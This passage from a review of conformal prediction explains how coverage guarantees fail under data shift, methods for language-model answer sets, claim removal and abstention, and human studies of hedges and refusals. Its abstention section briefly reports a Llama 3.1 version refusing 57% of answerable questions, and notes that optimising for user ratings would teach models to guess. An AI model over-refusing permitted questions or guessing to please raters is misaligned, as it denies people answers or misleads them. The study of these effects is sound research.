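CALCoDe was the only method to reach 95% coverage for every diagnosis with all four models on both collections, but its sets excluded almost no diagnoses. A display that ignored the photograph, listing all seven diagnoses 95.9% of the time and none otherwise, would match CALCoDe's average set size on ISIC 2019 and cover each diagnosis 95.9% of the time. CALCoDe also abstained on 13% of the ISIC 2019 images and 32% of the images in the other collection. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that adjusting thresholds cannot recover distinctions the model fails to make.

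Recalibrating on new labelled data is a more dependable way to restore coverage. In the tissue-image study, Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the new hospitals. But each new site needs its own labelled images, and recalibration can't make a poor model's prediction sets short. Retraining may make them shorter, but in Lee's study it recovered only 19 points of lost coverage, and the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

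### When "90%" is no longer true

If coverage at the new branch is 82.5%, a display that still reads "90%" fails the first test of honesty because its stated frequency is false. The designer may have calibrated correctly and not know that anything has changed. But the doctor cannot tell whether the figure is current, and "90%" gives her a reason to ignore her own doubts.

Automatic checks of the incoming data can't show whether the coverage figure still holds. In Lee's study, standard drift detectors, which compare new inputs with old ones, flagged all eight supply-chain tasks, including one that lost almost no coverage. Set length can't show it either, as the kidney models' single answers demonstrate. The clinic has to keep checking whether its sets contain the confirmed diagnoses of randomly chosen patients.

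A collapse in coverage like the one in the kidney models would show up quickly. In a sample of ten patients, the chance of five or more misses is less than 1 in 500 if coverage is 90%, but about 99 in 100 if coverage is 22%. Small drops take far longer to detect, as the earlier audit calculation showed.

Overall coverage can hide failures in part of the data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test in which a tenth of the images came from a corrupted source. Standard sets kept 90% coverage overall but fell short on the images where the model was unreliable. The clinic should also calculate coverage by patient group, diagnosis, site and set length. A random sample of 150 patients would include about 30 with dark skin. If the clinic investigates whenever seven or more of their sets miss the correct diagnosis, it has an 84% chance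 of detecting coverage of 70%, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm if coverage is really 90%. Repeated checks or checks of many groups need stricter limits.

The display could then replace the fixed guarantee with a measured result, such as "Of the last 300 patients we followed up at this clinic, the list included the right diagnosis for 264 (88%)." If coverage has fallen well below the target, the clinic should remove the percentage, and perhaps the sets, until it recalibrates.

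## Sets and abstentions for free-text answers

The prediction sets described so far need a fixed list of labels, such as seven skin diagnoses, so that the software can compare each label with a threshold. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) gives two reasons why standard conformal prediction does not fit open-ended questions: nobody can list every answer a language model might write, and many of those answers would mean the same thing.

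The question "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" has several correct answers, including "Kentucky", "near Hodgenville" and "on a farm in Kentucky". A set containing all three would be long without expressing any doubt. Researchers have tried showing several different answers, cutting the doubtful parts of one answer, and withholding the answer altogether.

### Sampling answers until one is likely to be acceptable

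*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of answers by asking the model the same question repeatedly. The software discards a new answer if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when a score for the whole set passes a threshold or it reaches a limit on the number of samples. For example, the first three samples might be "Hodgenville, Kentucky", "Hodgenville, KY" and "Springfield, Illinois". The software discards the second as a duplicate. If the set's score is high enough after the third, the reader sees the first and third.

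The designer chooses the thresholds on calibration questions with the *Learn then Test* procedure. The guarantee has two levels:

$$P\big(P(\text{set holds an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration data}) \ge 1-\varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of new questions will get a set that contains an acceptable answer. The proof assumes that the questions are drawn independently from one population. An answer is "acceptable" if it passes a test the designer supplies. For X-ray reports, that test compares the findings in each generated report with those of an expert radiologist, so the guarantee covers agreement with the radiologist, who may be wrong.

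A sampled set can contain only answers that the model produces. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) scores each calibration question by the lowest verifier score among its correct sampled answers, where lower is better. With 99 questions and a 90% target, the basic conformal threshold would be the 90th smallest of these scores. If the model produced no correct answer to ten of the questions, their scores are infinite, which makes the 90th smallest score infinite too. The designer then can't guarantee 90% even by showing every sample.

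The guarantee also doesn't cover the other answers in the set. A reader who has no idea where Lincoln was born can only guess between Hodgenville and Springfield.

### Removing claims until the rest are likely to be right

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep a single answer and make it less specific. A language model splits the answer into claims, each claim gets a confidence score, and the software removes those with low scores. Suppose the model's answer about Lincoln contains four claims, with these invented scores:

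| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in Kentucky | 0.98 | Yes |
| He was born on 12 February 1809 | 0.94 | Yes |
| He was born near Hodgenville | 0.85 | Yes |
| He was his parents' eldest child | 0.60 | No |

A threshold of 0.80 removes only the false claim. At 0.90 the reader also loses Hodgenville, and at 0.99 nothing is left.

To set the threshold, the designer finds, for each calibration question, the lowest threshold from which upwards no false claim survives. For the Lincoln question it is just above 0.60. With 99 questions and a 90% target, the final threshold is the 90th smallest of these values, and the usual rank argument gives

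$$P(\text{every remaining claim follows from the reference}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee applies to whole answers and, like basic coverage, holds on average over calibration samples. At least nine in ten answers should contain no errors, but the rest may contain several. In tests with GPT-4, removing claims raised the share of error-free answers from 30% to 80% for short biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while most of the claims remained.

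An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim. (An empty prediction set, by contrast, always counts as a miss.) Therefore

$$P(\text{no error}) = P(\text{empty}) + P(\text{not empty}) \times P(\text{no error} \mid \text{not empty}).$$

If a system meets a 90% target exactly and leaves 40% of its answers empty, only (0.90 − 0.40)/0.60 = 83% of the non-empty answers are free of errors. If 90% were empty, every non-empty answer could contain an error.

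*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested claim removal with several families of open models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3, on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from search engines. High factuality targets made the output much less useful because many answers became empty or vacuous, even though the models had enough reference material to answer each question. The paper recommends reporting the share of answers that are non-empty, the share of those that are error-free, and how often the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. "Lincoln was born in the United States" is non-empty and error-free, but it doesn't answer a question that asks for more detail.

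Removing a claim can also leave another without support. If the software deletes "Lincoln was born in 1809" but keeps "so he was 56 when he died", the reader can't check the reasoning. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by accounting for which claims depend on which. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method requires the true logical dependencies, which may not be available.

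The proof by Mohri and Hashimoto works with any judge of correctness, including experts, crowd workers and automated fact checkers, but the guarantee covers only correctness as that judge labels it. Chen and colleagues used a small language model, gpt-5-nano, as the judge after comparing its labels with people's. Suppose an automated judge finds no error in 900 of 1,000 filtered answers, but an expert would find one in 45 of those 900. If the expert also finds errors in the other 100, the true rate of error-free answers is 85.5%, not 90%, even though the designer calibrated correctly.

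Some tests are also small. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a run on 60 questions with targets of 90% and 95%. Even if all 60 were used for calibration, the long-run rate for a 90% target would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

### Abstaining when the answers disagree

A system can also use repeated samples to decide when to withhold an answer. Suppose it answers only when agreement among the samples is at least 0.7. If eight of ten samples place Lincoln's birth near Hodgenville, the agreement is 0.8 and the system answers. If the samples name five different towns, it abstains. The designer certifies the threshold the same way as for any other abstention rule.

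*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies fixed-sequence testing in this way, with a grid of 200 thresholds, to a language model that either gives or withholds an answer.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is an imperfect sign that they are correct. The software has to recognise that "Hodgenville" and "Kentucky" are compatible, and a model that has learned a popular mistake may repeat it ten times. If such mistakes are common, there may be no agreement threshold that keeps the error rate within the chosen limit.

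| Method | What the designer can guarantee | Who judges correctness | Where exchangeability is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled set | With 95% confidence, at least 90% of sets hold an acceptable answer | The designer's test, such as a comparison with a radiologist's report | A new hospital whose radiologists write differently |
| Claim removal | On average, at least 90% of answers contain no false claim | People or a model, using a reference text | Less famous subjects or different source documents |
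| Abstention | With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the answers given are wrong | A comparison with reference answers | Follow-up questions in a conversation |

Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee for claim removal failed when the questions changed or when they added distractors. Conversations pose a further problem because each question depends on what came before. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports how often models abstained after different earlier messages. When the evidence was neutral and the user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss abstained 41 percentage points more often than with no hint. When an earlier assistant message stated the claim confidently, Gemma abstained 32 points less often. The insisting user had asked the model to confirm the claim, so in some of those abstentions the model may only have been saying that it couldn't. Still, shifts this large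 mean a designer who calibrates on single questions can't assume the threshold works mid-conversation.

### ConfGuide

Risk control can also shorten the text a doctor has to read. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfGuide, a system for chest X-rays. One model scores 14 possible labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and conformal risk control determines which to list. A second model then writes arguments for and against each listed finding. The guarantee limits the average share of a patient's true findings that the list omits, but does not cover the written arguments.

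Shortening the guidance meant omitting many true findings. On the 202 calibration X-rays, an error level of 10% gave lists averaging 11.6 of the 14 findings. The researchers chose 45% because the omission rate was most stable around that level, and the average fell to 7.3. On 500 new X-rays, the lists omitted 43% of a patient's true findings on average. Few doctors would accept that rate, and stability is a weak reason for choosing the 45% level. The researchers also chose the level using the calibration images, so the usual guarantee does not strictly apply.

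In the main test, two language models played the doctor. When the arguments were added to the list, F1 rose from 47.1 to 50.8 for GPT-4o-mini and from 42.3 to 48.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed findings and false alarms. But the lists included pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) for eight of the nine patients who had it, and neither model confirmed it for any of them after reading the arguments. Only two people, both clinicians, tried ConfGuide, and they made 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues accept that only a large study with people could support reliable conclusions.

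### Doubt in the model's own words

Language models can also express doubt without any calibration, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it was Kentucky". This hedge states no frequency, so an auditor has nothing to test. It may still be informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives the accuracy of what two models wrote from their own knowledge, grouped by how they worded it:

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
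|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such words | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Answers with more confident wording were more accurate, but most readers would expect an answer marked "likely" to be right more than 42% of the time. The Qwen model also used none of these words in 67% of its answers. A designer could replace each phrase with its measured accuracy, which an auditor could check, as with the binned scores described earlier.

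A model's hedging can also reflect the style of its training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese texts, in which officials often profess ignorance before giving a detailed answer. The model expressed doubt more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), the opposite of what a reader needs. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from successive snapshots of a single training run.

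A model's own decision to abstain may track its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o, when given the option, abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold suits a person for whom an error is about 4.3 times as bad as an abstention. A patient asking about drug doses would presumably want a higher threshold. The 77% figure also does not guarantee any particular error rate.

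Models can abstain too rarely or too often. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail to decline unanswerable questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false statements among the answers it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

### How people respond to hedges and refusals

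Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes/no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") and the other in general terms ("It's unclear, but…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

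| People's accuracy | No model | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Model right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Model wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy significantly compared with plain answers, while the gain from general hedges could be due to chance. The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People without a model reported searching for 93% of the questions, which may explain why they did best.

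These results depend heavily on the model's low accuracy. If the rates in the table held for better models, people would do better with plain answers than with no model once the model was right more than 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the threshold would be 58%. Hedges tied to the model's real uncertainty might work better, but this experiment could not test that. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

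People like refusals even less. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people each rate 18 answers from a system that refused zero, two or four times. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than correct ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four. Training a model to maximise such ratings would therefore teach it to guess instead of refusing.

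Refusals did not make people rate the system's other answers as more accurate. They were right not to, because the researchers had made half of those answers false in every group. People might respond differently over time to a system that refuses more often when its answer would be wrong.

Wolczynski and colleagues also found no significant rise in self-rated experts' confidence in the advice after abstentions. In an exploratory analysis, however, abstention had a better effect on final accuracy for self-rated experts than for other people (*p* = 0.036). People may also view abstention more favorably when they use a system for their own work. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a qualitative study of a policy research assistant that explains its abstentions, most participants welcomed the abstentions, although one said that repeated "I don't know" answers would make them turn to Google.

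### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A model that always answers can also affect whether people admit they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Several stronger models often answered most of them correctly, though all of those tested failed on the hardest.

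In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the model and 3% when they could consult it. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the model and 9.2% with it. People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

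In the third study, paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten cents for a wrong one helped a little, raising the share of "I don't know" answers among people with the model from 2% to 8%. Among people with the same stakes but no model, the share was 41%. Advice from the model also reduced "I don't know" answers when it appeared without people asking for it. With no money at stake, the share was 1% with this automatic advice and 35% without it.

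The model in these experiments never abstained, so the experiments can't show how people respond to an abstention. They do suggest that withholding a bad answer could have a benefit that simulations miss, because the person might then admit ignorance or look the answer up. But that assumes people treat an abstention as if there were no model, and the clinicians who undertreated patients after an abstention apparently did not. An abstention rule would also have to catch the invented film details, and a rule based on agreement among repeated answers would miss them if the model invented the same detail each time.

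The results also don't show that people should say "I don't know" more often when a model is usually right. Following good advice is sensible, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether reliable advice has the same effect. A more direct experiment would mix questions the model gets right with ones it gets wrong, and compare a model that always answers with one that abstains under a certified threshold. Counting correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" separately would show whether people also say "I don't know" when the model abstains or guess instead.
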